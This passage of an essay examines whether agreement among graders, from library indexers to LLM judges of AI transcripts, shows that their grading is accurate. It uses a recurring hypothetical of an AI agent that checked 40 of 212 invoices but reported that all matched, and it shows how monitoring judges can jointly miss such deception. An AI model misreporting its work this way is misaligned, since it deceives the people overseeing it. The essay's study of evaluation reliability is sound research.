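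Agreement between people who indexed the same articles separately gives the US National Library of Medicine, which maintains MeSH, a ceiling for its indexing program, the Medical Text Indexer. According to a table in *12 years on*, people's main headings matched 48.2 percent of the time in a 1983 study of 760 articles. In 2014 the program's consistency with human indexers was 35.2 percent on about 673,000 articles. A version called First Line reached 48.9 percent on about 27,000. At face value, First Line had become as consistent with people as people were with each other.

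First Line had an advantage, though, because the library used it for journals on which the program already did well, and because people revised its terms instead of indexing those articles from scratch. The human figure was also three decades old, and such figures vary between studies. The same table lists 39 percent, leaving out check tags, for 50 articles that people indexed by hand in 1981. Compared with that figure, the ordinary program, at 35.3 percent, was about four points below people instead of thirteen.

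### The same ceiling for model judges

*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to judges that grade reviews of software designs. AI agents read real design proposals and listed flaws and fixes, and the judges decided whether each response covered the points that expert reviewers had raised. Two people independently labelled 852 of these decisions and agreed on 89.6 percent (kappa 0.75). A single judge verdict agreed with a person 89.9 percent of the time on average (kappa 0.74).

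A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make mistakes that people don't. Hamblin and colleagues also combined nine verdicts from three models into a majority verdict. It agreed with one person on 92.4 percent of decisions and with the other on 89.7 percent, at least as often as the two people agreed with each other. But it matched only 95.8 percent of the 763 decisions on which both people agreed, so it contradicted both of them about 32 times, and those cases are the most worth reading.

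Many comparisons flatter the judge by comparing it with the average of several people, while comparing the people only with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed with human scores better than the people agreed among themselves, and the paper gives this as the likely reason, since averaging smooths out individual noise. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose any two people's scores correlate at r, and the judge is just one more grader of the same quality. Its correlation with the average of k people is:

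r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the scores of any two people correlate at 0.5, a judge exactly as good as one person will correlate at 0.61 with the average of three people's scores. The judge will therefore look better than a person if its 0.61 is compared with the 0.5 between two people.

### Replacing one human

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test that avoids this problem. At least three people label a sample of 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and scores both that person and the judge on how well they match the remaining people, item by item. The judge's "advantage probability" is the share of items on which it matches them at least as well as the excluded person does. The person's is the share on which the reverse is true, and ties count for both. The judge beats that person if a statistical test supports:

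judge's probability > person's probability − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person. The researcher repeats the test for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose Ann is one of three people who label 100 transcripts. The judge matches the other two better than Ann does on 10 transcripts, worse on 12, and equally well on 78. Counting ties for both, the probabilities are 0.88 for the judge and 0.90 for Ann. With ε at 0.2, the judge beats Ann in the test, with a p-value of about 0.0001. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.046, which would not be significant after correcting for comparisons with three people.

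The choice of ε can decide the test's result. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the human annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, because experts cost more. Accounting for cost is sensible, but the higher ε makes the test more lenient when the annotators are experts, whose labels are probably better.

None of the six models they tried, all now old, passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found GPT-4 about level with people. That doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because a judge can fail simply because the sample is too small to prove that it is good enough. Each person had labelled only about 80 items, and GPT-4o still matched the other people's labels at least as well as a randomly chosen person did on 77 percent of items.

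In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the judge's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10 percent. The 18 models they tested passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings, or in 95 with the best prompt for each.

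Omar and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that agreement tracks quality. One of their datasets, of small photographs, has a separate gold standard, so they could check whether the judges that passed were accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. But people were 94 percent accurate on these photographs, and less clear-cut judgments, such as whether a borderline statement is a lie, may not have a correct answer.

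Both tests only establish whether a model can replace one member of a human panel, but developers usually want it to replace the whole panel. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) replaced one of five people rating written explanations with a model, and the larger models mostly maintained or raised agreement. Yet the best model's ratings correlated with the human majority at only 0.72 on average. The majority rating of two people and a model correlated with that of the original five people at 0.83 at best, compared with 0.89 for three people.

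### Validations of alignment judges

Petri is an automated auditing tool in which one model stages conversations with the model under test and judges score the transcripts. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri in alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement of an updated version, *Petri 2.0* (2026), gives scores from three judge models but no comparison with human labels.

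Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Bloom*, which describes a related Anthropic tool of the same name that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

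With 40 transcripts, the plausible range around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and because the transcripts cover 12 behaviours, each behaviour has only three or four. The figure is also the best of 11, and Gupta and colleagues note that they had refined the judge's prompts around the failures of these two Claude models. They don't report how well two people would have agreed on the same transcripts, so we can't compare 0.86 with human agreement.

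Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the score is 7 or more, so a judge's harshness matters as well as its ranking. Gupta and colleagues checked this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most in the low and high groups.

Their other check doesn't depend on agreement. They instructed models to show ten different quirks, and Bloom's scores separated nine of the ten from the ordinary versions of the same models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much. This is good evidence that the whole tool responds to behaviour, although a quirk written into the instructions may be easier to spot than one that arose in training.

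Other validations are similarly small. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 between a judge of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the consensus of human raters. The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.58. The averaging effect probably explains some of that difference. Only 9 of the 73 responses were sycophantic, and the 95 percent interval for the judge's kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00, so the judge could be better or worse than a single person.

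*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) had people check ten audits for each of its judges, and one judge agreed with the human label on seven. Even if the ten were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The paper reasonably presents the check only as a way to catch a badly miscalibrated judge. It also attributes one disagreement to the person misreading the rubric. That may well be right, but human labels that the researchers can overrule don't set much of an upper limit on a judge's accuracy.

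### Which people, and which items

A human ceiling is informative only if the raters knew how to do the job and the items resemble those the judge will grade. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much the choice of raters matters, using SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence and fluency. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

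One crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with the average of the others, compared with 0.76 for an expert, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. But most people would want the ratings in order to compare the 16 systems that had written the summaries, and only the experts' ratings showed a detectable difference between them. Narayanan claims only that the two panels were not interchangeable, not that either was right.

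Agreement within each panel would not have revealed this. The crowdworkers were more consistent (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) than the experts were in their first round (0.41). The experts reached 0.71 in a second round, after seeing one another's scores. Showing graders each other's answers raises the level of agreement they can reach, but it also removes the independence that made their agreement useful as evidence of quality.

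Weak human graders set a standard so low that almost any judge can meet it. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak graders to help a judge pass their test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but sometimes passed when it was lower. They recommend using their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

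Unrepresentative items can make a poor judge look nearly as good as a person. Suppose a validation set has 180 plainly harmless transcripts and 20 hard ones. Two trained people agree on all the easy transcripts and 16 of the hard ones, or 98 percent overall. A judge that labels the easy ones correctly and the hard ones by coin toss will agree with either person about 95 percent of the time. Few developers would reject a judge over a difference of three percentage points. On the hard transcripts alone, the two people agree 80 percent of the time, while the judge agrees with either of them about 50 percent of the time.

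## The case that graders can agree and be wrong

For nearly as long as researchers have studied consistency, some have doubted that it is a sign of quality. *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* (Cooper, 1969) states two hypotheses about how consistency might be connected to quality, then gives one counterexample that defeats both. Cooper concluded that consistency figures would mean little as clues to quality until someone derived equations connecting them to successful retrieval.

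A small example, with made-up numbers that are not Cooper's, shows how indexing can be consistent but poor. Suppose each indexer gives the trial of glasses and falls a single heading, either "accidental falls" or "eyeglasses". Of the people who would want the paper, 80 percent search under "accidental falls" and 20 percent under "eyeglasses". If q is the share of indexers who choose "accidental falls", two indexers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a searcher finds the paper with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q).

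| Indexers who choose "accidental falls" | Chance that two indexers agree | Searchers who find the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 35% |
| 0% | 100% | 20% |

Suppose the indexers start in the middle row and their manager wants more consistency. The manager could tell everyone to index trials by outcome, or tell everyone to index them by treatment. Either rule raises agreement from 50 to 100 percent. Indexing by outcome raises the searchers' success from 50 to 80 percent, while indexing by treatment cuts it to 20 percent. So indexers can do worse work after switching to a more consistent method.

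In a case this simple, the equation that Cooper wanted is easy to derive. If A is the agreement between indexers and s is the share of searchers who use the more popular heading, then:

success = 1/2 ± (s − 1/2)√(2A − 1)

The sign is plus if most indexers choose the heading that most searchers use, and minus otherwise. We can't determine the sign or s from agreement between indexers. If the searchers were evenly split, consistency would make no difference to them.

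A real vocabulary has thousands of headings, and searchers combine them, so a general equation would be far harder to find. *Indexing and retrieval performance* (Soergel, 1994) analysed the logic of the problem 25 years later and concluded that retrieval depends chiefly on how well the indexing matches the individual query. Comparisons between indexers don't take the query into account.

Bad training can produce a wrong consensus. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, points out that indexers who rely too much on titles tend to be consistent but bad. If the trial's title is "New spectacles for older villagers", indexers who work from it will choose headings for eyeglasses, old people and rural health, and none will add falls. Treating agreement as evidence of quality means assuming that graders make their mistakes independently, but these indexers' mistakes have the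 same cause. Similarly, model judges that read only the invoice agent's final message would all see its claim that the March invoices match the statement, and would all pass the agent even though it had checked only 40 of the 212 invoices.

### What agreement implies about error

Golub and colleagues cite Soergel's point that high consistency is necessary but not sufficient for correct indexing. Two indexers must produce identical lists if both find the correct set of terms, but they can also produce identical lists by making the same mistakes.

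With yes/no labels, the asymmetry becomes an exact bound. Assume that every transcript has one correct label. When two judges disagree about a transcript, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Let A be the share of transcripts on which they agree, and w the share on which they are both wrong. Each disagreement adds one mistake to their combined total and each shared mistake adds two, so dividing by two gives:

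average error = (1 − A)/2 + w

Since w can be anything from 0 to A, the average error lies between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. Two judges who agree on 90 percent of transcripts could have an average error anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

Low agreement therefore shows that judges make many errors. If two judges agree on only 60 percent of transcripts, their average error rate is at least 20 percent, whatever the reason for their disagreements. With two labels, higher agreement lowers this minimum but raises the maximum, because both judges could be wrong on every transcript where they agree. With more than two labels, the minimum is the same but the maximum is always 100 percent, since both judges can also be wrong when they disagree.

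In the formula, the average error also depends heavily on whether the judges' mistakes are independent. If they are, w is only about 0.3 percent for two equally accurate judges who agree 90 percent of the time. Each additional percentage point of shared mistakes raises the average error by one point without changing the agreement rate.

Developers would notice if two judges were wrong 95 percent of the time, but they could more easily miss a large shared error about something rare. Suppose 20 of 200 transcripts contain deception, 15 of them as subtle as the invoice agent's, and both judges flag only the five blatant cases. Their agreement is 100 percent and their kappa is 1.00. Each judge misclassifies only 7.5 percent of the transcripts, but its detection rate, the share of true cases it flags, is 25 percent. The developers would publish a deception rate of 2.5 percent instead of 10 percent.

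A common way to check labels is to send the disagreements to a person and accept the rest. This corrects the mistakes the judges don't share but doesn't change w. To estimate w, somebody has to read a sample of the transcripts the judges agree on. In the example, a careful reader who checked 60 of them at random would have more than a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 15 missed cases.

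### Agreement among models and agreement with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) investigated how often model judges share mistakes. They used 42 judges and two collections of questions and answers in Indian languages. Fifteen of the judges were ordinary models, and the other 27 were versions the researchers had adapted with extra training or worked examples.

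The more informative collection covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages: Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu. Three people independently scored each of 1,182 answers, as did five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B). They used three rubrics: task quality (whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can verify), linguistic acceptability, and hallucinations (content that the answering model made up). Mukherjee and colleagues class the last two as subjective, which is slightly odd for hallucinations, since people can often look up whether a claim is true.

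The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two graders.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as the people did. But agreement between a judge and a person was only 58 percent of the human level for linguistic acceptability and 66 percent for hallucinations, compared with 88 percent for task quality.

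Random noise can't explain this. If judges and people were all responding to the same quality, each with independent noise, the correlation between a judge and a person should be roughly the geometric mean of the judge-judge and person-person correlations. That mean is 0.36 on both subjective rubrics, but the actual judge-person correlations were 0.21 and 0.24. The judges must have shared something that the people didn't, or vice versa.

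The verifiable rubric reduced the problem, but agreement on task quality was still 0.11 higher between two judges than between a judge and a person, the same margin as for hallucinations. Much of the improvement came from judges and people all agreeing more.

Mukherjee and colleagues set one of three people aside and compared both that person and each judge with the same reference, the average of the other two people, so that averaging would not favor the judges. Comparing each judge with the average of all three people would have raised its task-quality correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. They convert the correlations into angles, where 0 degrees is a perfect correlation and 90 degrees is none. On average, the judges were further from the reference than the excluded person by 4 degrees on task quality, 9 on hallucinations and 11 on linguistic acceptability.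 The best single judge was closer than the excluded person only on task quality.

The judges also used a narrower range of scores than people did. When the researchers stretched the judges' scores to fit the human distribution, the angles hardly changed, so the judges were ranking the answers differently, not just scoring more cautiously.

The second collection consists of community-health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with the human labels. This gap is larger but harder to interpret, because the collection merges the labels of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how much they agreed. If they chose almost at random, no judge could have matched their labels.

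Training three models on human ratings widened the spread of their scores on the health answers from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than it, but raised their correlation with people's scores only from 0.08 to 0.13. One model reached 0.18 when the researchers also showed it human-rated examples as it judged.

Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, though the study didn't test it directly. The three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies, so a developer who builds a panel of judges from different companies can't assume that their errors will be independent.

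These results may not apply widely. Only one rubric was verifiable, and the difference between judge–judge and judge–person agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. A difference between judges and people also doesn't show which side is wrong. People who use Tamil every day are presumably better than the models at telling whether Tamil sounds right, but a person who doesn't look things up could easily miss a hallucination that all five models recognise.

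### Right labels from the wrong passages

A judge can also agree with people for bad reasons. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, used two test sets of Wikipedia articles, from 2009 and 2010, in which human assessors had highlighted all the text relevant to each of 120 search requests. They asked models to judge whether whole articles were relevant and, separately, to extract the relevant text from articles people had judged relevant.

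On the 2009 set, the small model Llama 3.1 8B accepted 90 percent of the relevant articles, while GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 61 percent. A developer who tested the models on relevant articles alone would choose Llama. But Llama also accepted 70 percent of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked highest, compared with 22 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Much of Llama's agreement with people came from its tendency to accept articles whether or not they were relevant.

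Llama highlighted just as much text. With one set of worked examples, it marked more than half of the article in 81 percent of cases. On average, it marked 71 percent of the text that people had highlighted, but people had highlighted only 52 percent of the text it marked. GPT-4.1-mini's averages with the same examples were 81 and 58 percent. Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several separate places. Llama's highlighting also tended to be less precise when only a small part of a long article was relevant. A judge looking for one decisive line in an agent's log is in the same situation.

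We can't tell from these figures how often a correct verdict rested on the wrong passage. The models gave verdicts and passages in response to separate prompts, and Saha and colleagues don't match the two article by article. There is also little information about how closely two people's highlighting would match, and the models are small and dated. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, was more precise on the hardest articles, but the researchers chose those articles because the first two models failed on them, so almost any other model would have looked like an improvement.

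Developers could still use the method to check their own judges. Suppose two judges flag the invoice agent. One quotes the agent's false report to the firm, and the other quotes the website error in the log. They agree on the label but not on what the agent did wrong. The second judge might well flag another agent that met the same error and reported it honestly.

### Direct tests also rest on judgment

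Defenders of consistency can reasonably reply that any verdict that consistent indexing is bad is itself a human judgment. Golub and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which 40 people assessed the subject classes that a program had assigned to web pages. Despite detailed instructions, different people rated the same class for the same page as correct, partly correct and incorrect.

Testing the indexing through retrieval also relies on people's judgments, in this case of which documents are relevant. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) examined a wide range of retrieval test collections and found a high level of inconsistency in these judgments. Researchers also check gold standards by measuring agreement among the indexers who made them, which is circular if the gold standard is meant to test whether agreement means quality. If every available measure depends on somebody's opinion,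 Rolling's case for using the one that takes the least work looks stronger.

Golub and colleagues accept that every test depends on human judgment, and recommend combining tests that depend on different kinds. To build a gold standard, two professional indexers, two subject experts and two ordinary users each assign terms to 20 documents in each of three subject areas. The researchers merge these terms with those from the programs being tested. Two senior indexers, and preferably two more users, then remove wrong terms from the combined list and add missing ones. If an indexer has a habit of working from titles, a subject expert is less likely to share it than another indexer with the same training.

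Golub and colleagues also recommend testing the indexing in use. For programs that suggest terms to indexers, they recommend observing indexers over an extended period to see which suggestions they accept and how much time the programs save. To test retrieval, they recommend having users search a collection of about 10,000 documents, on both their own topics and assigned ones, and rate the documents they find. The researchers run each query on all the available indexing at once, so they can see what each method would have missed and trace the failure to particular terms.

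Searchers make mistakes too, but they judge whether a paper helps them, while indexers judge what it is about. If every indexer described the trial of glasses from its title, another indexer who worked from titles would see nothing wrong. A searcher interested in falls would recognise the paper as useful once another method had retrieved it, and the researchers would then discover that the heading for falls was missing.

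Testing an index in use can also reveal problems that agreement figures cannot. Consistency studies compare indexers one document at a time, but a searcher needs different documents on the same topic to share terms. In a 1979 study by Albright, described by Golub and colleagues, ten topics had 80 relevant documents each, and retrieving all 80 took an average of 44 different terms. Two indexers could have chosen identical terms for every one of those documents without making the search any easier.

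The full procedure takes a lot of work. Golub and colleagues call their recommendations their "best intuition", since they knew of no research on how many indexers or documents are enough. They also mention that a gold standard can be improved with less work by assessing only the terms on which it and the new indexing differ. This assumes that the shared terms are correct, so it would miss any mistakes the two have in common. Golub and colleagues note that evaluators could check the shared terms again, and checking at least a sample would be worthwhile.

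The nearest equivalent of a test in use for model judges is a case where the developers know the facts in advance. They could set up a hundred versions of the invoice task, make the bank's website fail in half of them, and use the agent's log to count the invoices it checked. They would then know which of the agent's reports were false without asking any grader, and could count how many of those the judge flagged. They would still need someone to judge which false reports were deceptive.

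## The case that some disagreement is not error

The formulas that connect agreement with accuracy assume that every item has one correct label. Librarians have questioned this assumption for decades, because it is often unclear what a document's one correct subject would be. They use the term "aboutness" for what an indexer tries to identify. *The wisdom of the cataloguers* (Steele, 2011) reports that R. A. Fairthorne brought the idea into information science in 1969 and distinguished what an author intended a document to be about from what the document expresses.

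The philosopher and librarian Patrick Wilson had argued a year earlier that no method can settle what a document's subject is. An indexer can ask what the author was trying to do, which topic dominates, which concepts and references appear most often, or which parts are essential to the work. For the paper about glasses and falls, these methods could easily give different answers. Its authors may have set out to prevent falls, while most of their pages and references are about eyesight.

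### What a document is about, and for whom

In document-centred indexing, the indexer looks for the subject in the text. The Library of Congress tells its cataloguers to analyse the contents of a work, consider what the author and publisher intended, and keep their own opinions out of the headings. Request-oriented indexing starts instead with the people who might need the document.

Hjørland's *Request oriented indexing* gives the example of a feminist studies library, which may index a document differently from a historical library. If both owned the account books of a Victorian cotton mill, the first might choose a heading for women's wages and the second a heading for the textile industry, and neither would have misread the books. Hjørland prefers the name "policy-based indexing", because a library can index for a purpose without data about its users.

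The reader's situation matters even when the topic is clear. Golub and colleagues describe Soergel's distinction between three kinds of relevance. A document is topically relevant if it sheds light on a question, pertinent if the person asking can also understand and apply it, and useful if it adds to what that person already knows. The trial of glasses might be useful to a district nurse, too technical for one of the nurse's patients, and old news to a researcher who studies falls. Indexers with different readers in mind may reasonably choose different terms.

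In *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, Hjørland sees indexing as choosing the aspects of a document that matter for a particular service, so two indexers with different goals can disagree without either making a mistake. Hjørland objects that consistency research seems to assume there is an objectively best way to index each document, which most indexers come close to achieving. Under that assumption, any difference between two indexers looks like measurement error.

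Jens-Erik Mai, whom Golub and colleagues cite, argues that people at other times and places may find meanings in a document that no single indexer could have anticipated. Someone who indexed a ship's weather records in 1930, for example, could not have known that climate researchers would want them. This is a good reason to expect two competent indexers' lists to differ, since each will be incomplete in its own way. But some headings are still indefensible, such as horse racing for the trial of glasses. Golub and colleagues conclude only that indexers must do their best with the intended users in mind.

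Some disagreement between organisations is error, even when their purposes differ. Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, found low consistency between indexers in different organisations and attributed part of the inconsistency to indexing errors.

### Headings that are clearly right or wrong

Elaine Svenonius and Dorothy McGarry argued the opposite in a 1993 study of 100 books. According to *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, they hypothesized that the choice of a Library of Congress subject heading is clearly right or wrong at least 80 percent of the time. They concluded that cataloguers can assign headings objectively. To make headings more consistent, they recommended better links between related headings, more notes on what each heading covers, and better training. The 80 percent figure was their hypothesis, not a measured rate of correct cataloguing,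 and even if it is right, up to a fifth of choices might not be clearly right or wrong.

Under the Library of Congress's rules, a heading can be plainly wrong. A topic qualifies for a heading only if it takes up at least 20 percent of the work. If 90 pages of a 300-page history of London are about cholera, the book qualifies for a heading on cholera, but if only 20 pages are, it doesn't. Two cataloguers who disagree about this can settle it by counting the pages.

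In 1997, the librarian Thomas Mann replied to an article that had put consistency at 10 to 20 percent and called disagreement inevitable. He argued that the rule of specific entry, which tells cataloguers to choose the heading that fits the topic most closely, creates an "objective right and wrong". Steele objects that the Library's own manual describes specificity as a relation between a heading and a particular work, so a cataloguer still has to judge how well the heading fits.

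Steele illustrates the problem using Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*. In 36 records from 20 academic libraries in six countries, "Learning and scholarship" appeared 32 times, "Civilization--History" 21 times, "Postmodernism" and "Knowledge, Theory of" 12 times each, and "Learning and scholarship--Europe" once. Steele calls all five headings valid, meaning only that the Library of Congress authorises them. The book came out in 1966, well before philosophers commonly used the word "postmodernism", so a document-centred cataloguer could call that heading a mistake, but a request-oriented cataloguer could defend it by arguing that students of postmodernism will look for Foucault.

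Libraries seem to agree on much of what matters. *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026) compared the headings for 465,187 works that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton had all catalogued. For 93.3 percent of them, the libraries' headings shared at least one concept, though often in different words. Some of these matches probably come from libraries copying each other's records, and libraries that share one concept may still disagree about the rest. Still, the figure fits Svenonius and McGarry's view that most books have a subject that a competent cataloguer can get right or wrong. Hjørland's and Mai's arguments seem strongest for the additional headings, where the cataloguer has to guess who will search for the book.

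### When a rubric allows more than one answer

The same dispute also arises over model judges. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a rubric permits more than one reasonable answer. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they call this rating indeterminacy. Researchers usually make each human rater choose one label (forced choice), then score model judges on how often they match the most common choice. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose asking raters for a "response set", meaning every label they consider reasonable.

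Suppose ten people read the invoice agent's transcript.

| Labels the person considers reasonable | People | Label the person picks if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Only "deceptive" | 2 | Deceptive |
| Only "not deceptive" | 2 | Not deceptive |
| Both | 6 | Not deceptive |

Under forced choice, eight people pick "not deceptive" and two pick "deceptive". The response sets show that eight people would accept "deceptive" and eight would accept "not deceptive". If the developers flag every transcript that at least half of readers would accept as deceptive, they would flag this one if they used the response sets, but not if they used the votes. People who are paying attention don't pick a label they consider unreasonable, so forced choice can understate how many people would accept a label but not overstate it.

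The votes would also have been eight to two if eight people had thought "not deceptive" was the only reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues proved that researchers can't generally infer response sets from forced choices, even if nobody makes a mistake. They can if the question has an option for every possible set. Here that would mean adding "maybe" and telling people to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

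Researchers can compare a judge with people by asking the judge for response sets too. For each label on each item, they find the difference between the share of people who accept the label and the share of the judge's runs that include it. They then square these differences and average them over all labels and items. A lower average means a better match.

A made-up example shows how forced choice can lead developers to select the wrong judge. Of 100 transcripts, 30 are plainly deceptive, 30 are plainly honest, and 40 could reasonably get either label. People who have to choose label those 40 honest. Judge A does the same, but it also labels 10 of the plainly deceptive transcripts honest. Judge B gets all 60 plain cases right and labels the other 40 deceptive. Judge A agrees with people's forced choices 90 percent of the time and judge B only 60 percent, so the developers would pick A. If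 both judges instead gave every reasonable label, and recognised that either label was reasonable for the 40 open cases, B would match people on all 100 transcripts and A on 90.

In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method chose judges that performed as much as 31 percent worse than the ones their method chose. The first version of their work contains a more detailed example, in which five models judged whether online comments were toxic. The dataset held only forced choices, and "not toxic" and "hard to say" were merged into one answer, so they had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the chosen judge agreed with people about whether to block a comment.

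| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by forced-choice agreement | Judge chosen by comparing response sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% |

Comparing response sets selected a much better judge when hidden disagreement was common, but a much worse one when it was rare. The example therefore supports collecting response sets more than it supports assuming their contents. It also shows that a measure designed for open questions can do badly on mostly settled ones.

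A better set of options may be the cheapest improvement. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. Random human error affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice questions did, because random error made the human labels equally noisy for every judge.

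### Texts that divide both people and models

If some items are open to more than one reading, models should disagree with each other about the same items that people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with yes/no questions from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. They took 100 texts from each study and labelled them separately, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same written rules.

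Nakamura and colleagues set aside one of the three people at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where people were more consistent, the models matched the third person on about 89 percent of texts when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81 and 65 percent. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people. In the more consistent studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5 percent of the time on texts that people agreed on and 25 percent of the time on texts that divided them.

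Experts also had difficulty with the texts that divided the models. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited political scientists who worked on the topic and gave them 20 texts per study. Half were easy texts, on which the models had mostly agreed, and half were hard texts, which had divided them. The experts agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on the easy texts and 60 percent on the hard ones, not far above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 60 percent of the easy texts and 66 percent of the hard ones. Their low agreement on easy texts looks more like inattention than ambiguity, although across all 14 studies crowdworkers did disagree more on hard texts.

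Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person should not automatically count as the model's error, and their results support this well. They also interpret the pattern of disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in the texts or the rules. The evidence for that is weaker, because hard questions with right answers would produce the same pattern. For example, people multiplying in their heads disagree more about 487 × 316 than about 12 × 12, though each has only one answer.

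The drop from 89 to 66 percent could appear even if a model never made a mistake. Suppose every text had a correct label, and the third person found it for 89 percent of the texts the others agreed on and 66 percent of the texts they disagreed on. A perfect model would then match that person at those rates. The models in the study were not all perfect, since they disagreed with each other, but every text could still have had a correct label that the models found hard to identify.

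A further experiment gives better evidence of ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues studied whether texts dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Krippendorff's alpha among the three human labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar agreement with them. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have come from the original rules. Some of the gain may have come from practice, though, because the three had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves.

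### Telling an open question from a hard one

Researchers can identify the kind of disagreement by looking at what reduces it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the grader lacks the context to work out what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More evidence should reduce disagreement caused by ambiguity, and a clearer rule should reduce disagreement caused by vagueness.

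If two graders agree once they have both seen the same passage or learned the same missing fact, their original disagreement probably came from an oversight or a gap in the evidence. If they agree only after someone writes a clearer rule, the people who wrote the rubric may have left a decision open. They did if an equally clear rule could have produced the opposite label and still suited the purpose of the evaluation, and in that case neither grader misread the item.

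Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, because one grader may have given in to the other. A useful check is to show new graders the evidence from the discussion, without the verdict, and see whether they reach the same label. Discussion can also fail to produce agreement, as it largely did for Gull's teams.

Disagreement that survives every attempt to resolve it does not prove that a question has no right answer. For example, one judge might mark the factual label "the agent checked every invoice" as true, relying on the agent's final report, while another marks it false. When both are shown the line in the log where the agent stops after 40 invoices, the first judge corrects its mistake. If the log had been lost, the two might never have agreed, but the label would still have had a right answer.

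Missing context, rather than error, can lead judges to disagree about an evaluative label such as "sycophantic". Suppose a man asks an assistant what it thinks of a story he has written for his grandmother's eightieth birthday. The assistant notices three weaknesses, mentions one, and calls the story wonderful. One judge labels the reply sycophantic, and another considers it tactful. If they then learned that he also plans to enter the story in a competition, both might call the reply sycophantic.

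If the story really is just for the party, the judges may know all the relevant facts and still disagree. They would agree if they followed a rule that counts any withheld criticism as sycophancy, or one that counts only praise that could lead the user into a bad decision. As with the mill's account books, the right label depends on what people will use it for. The first rule suits developers who want to measure candour, and the second suits those who want to prevent harm.

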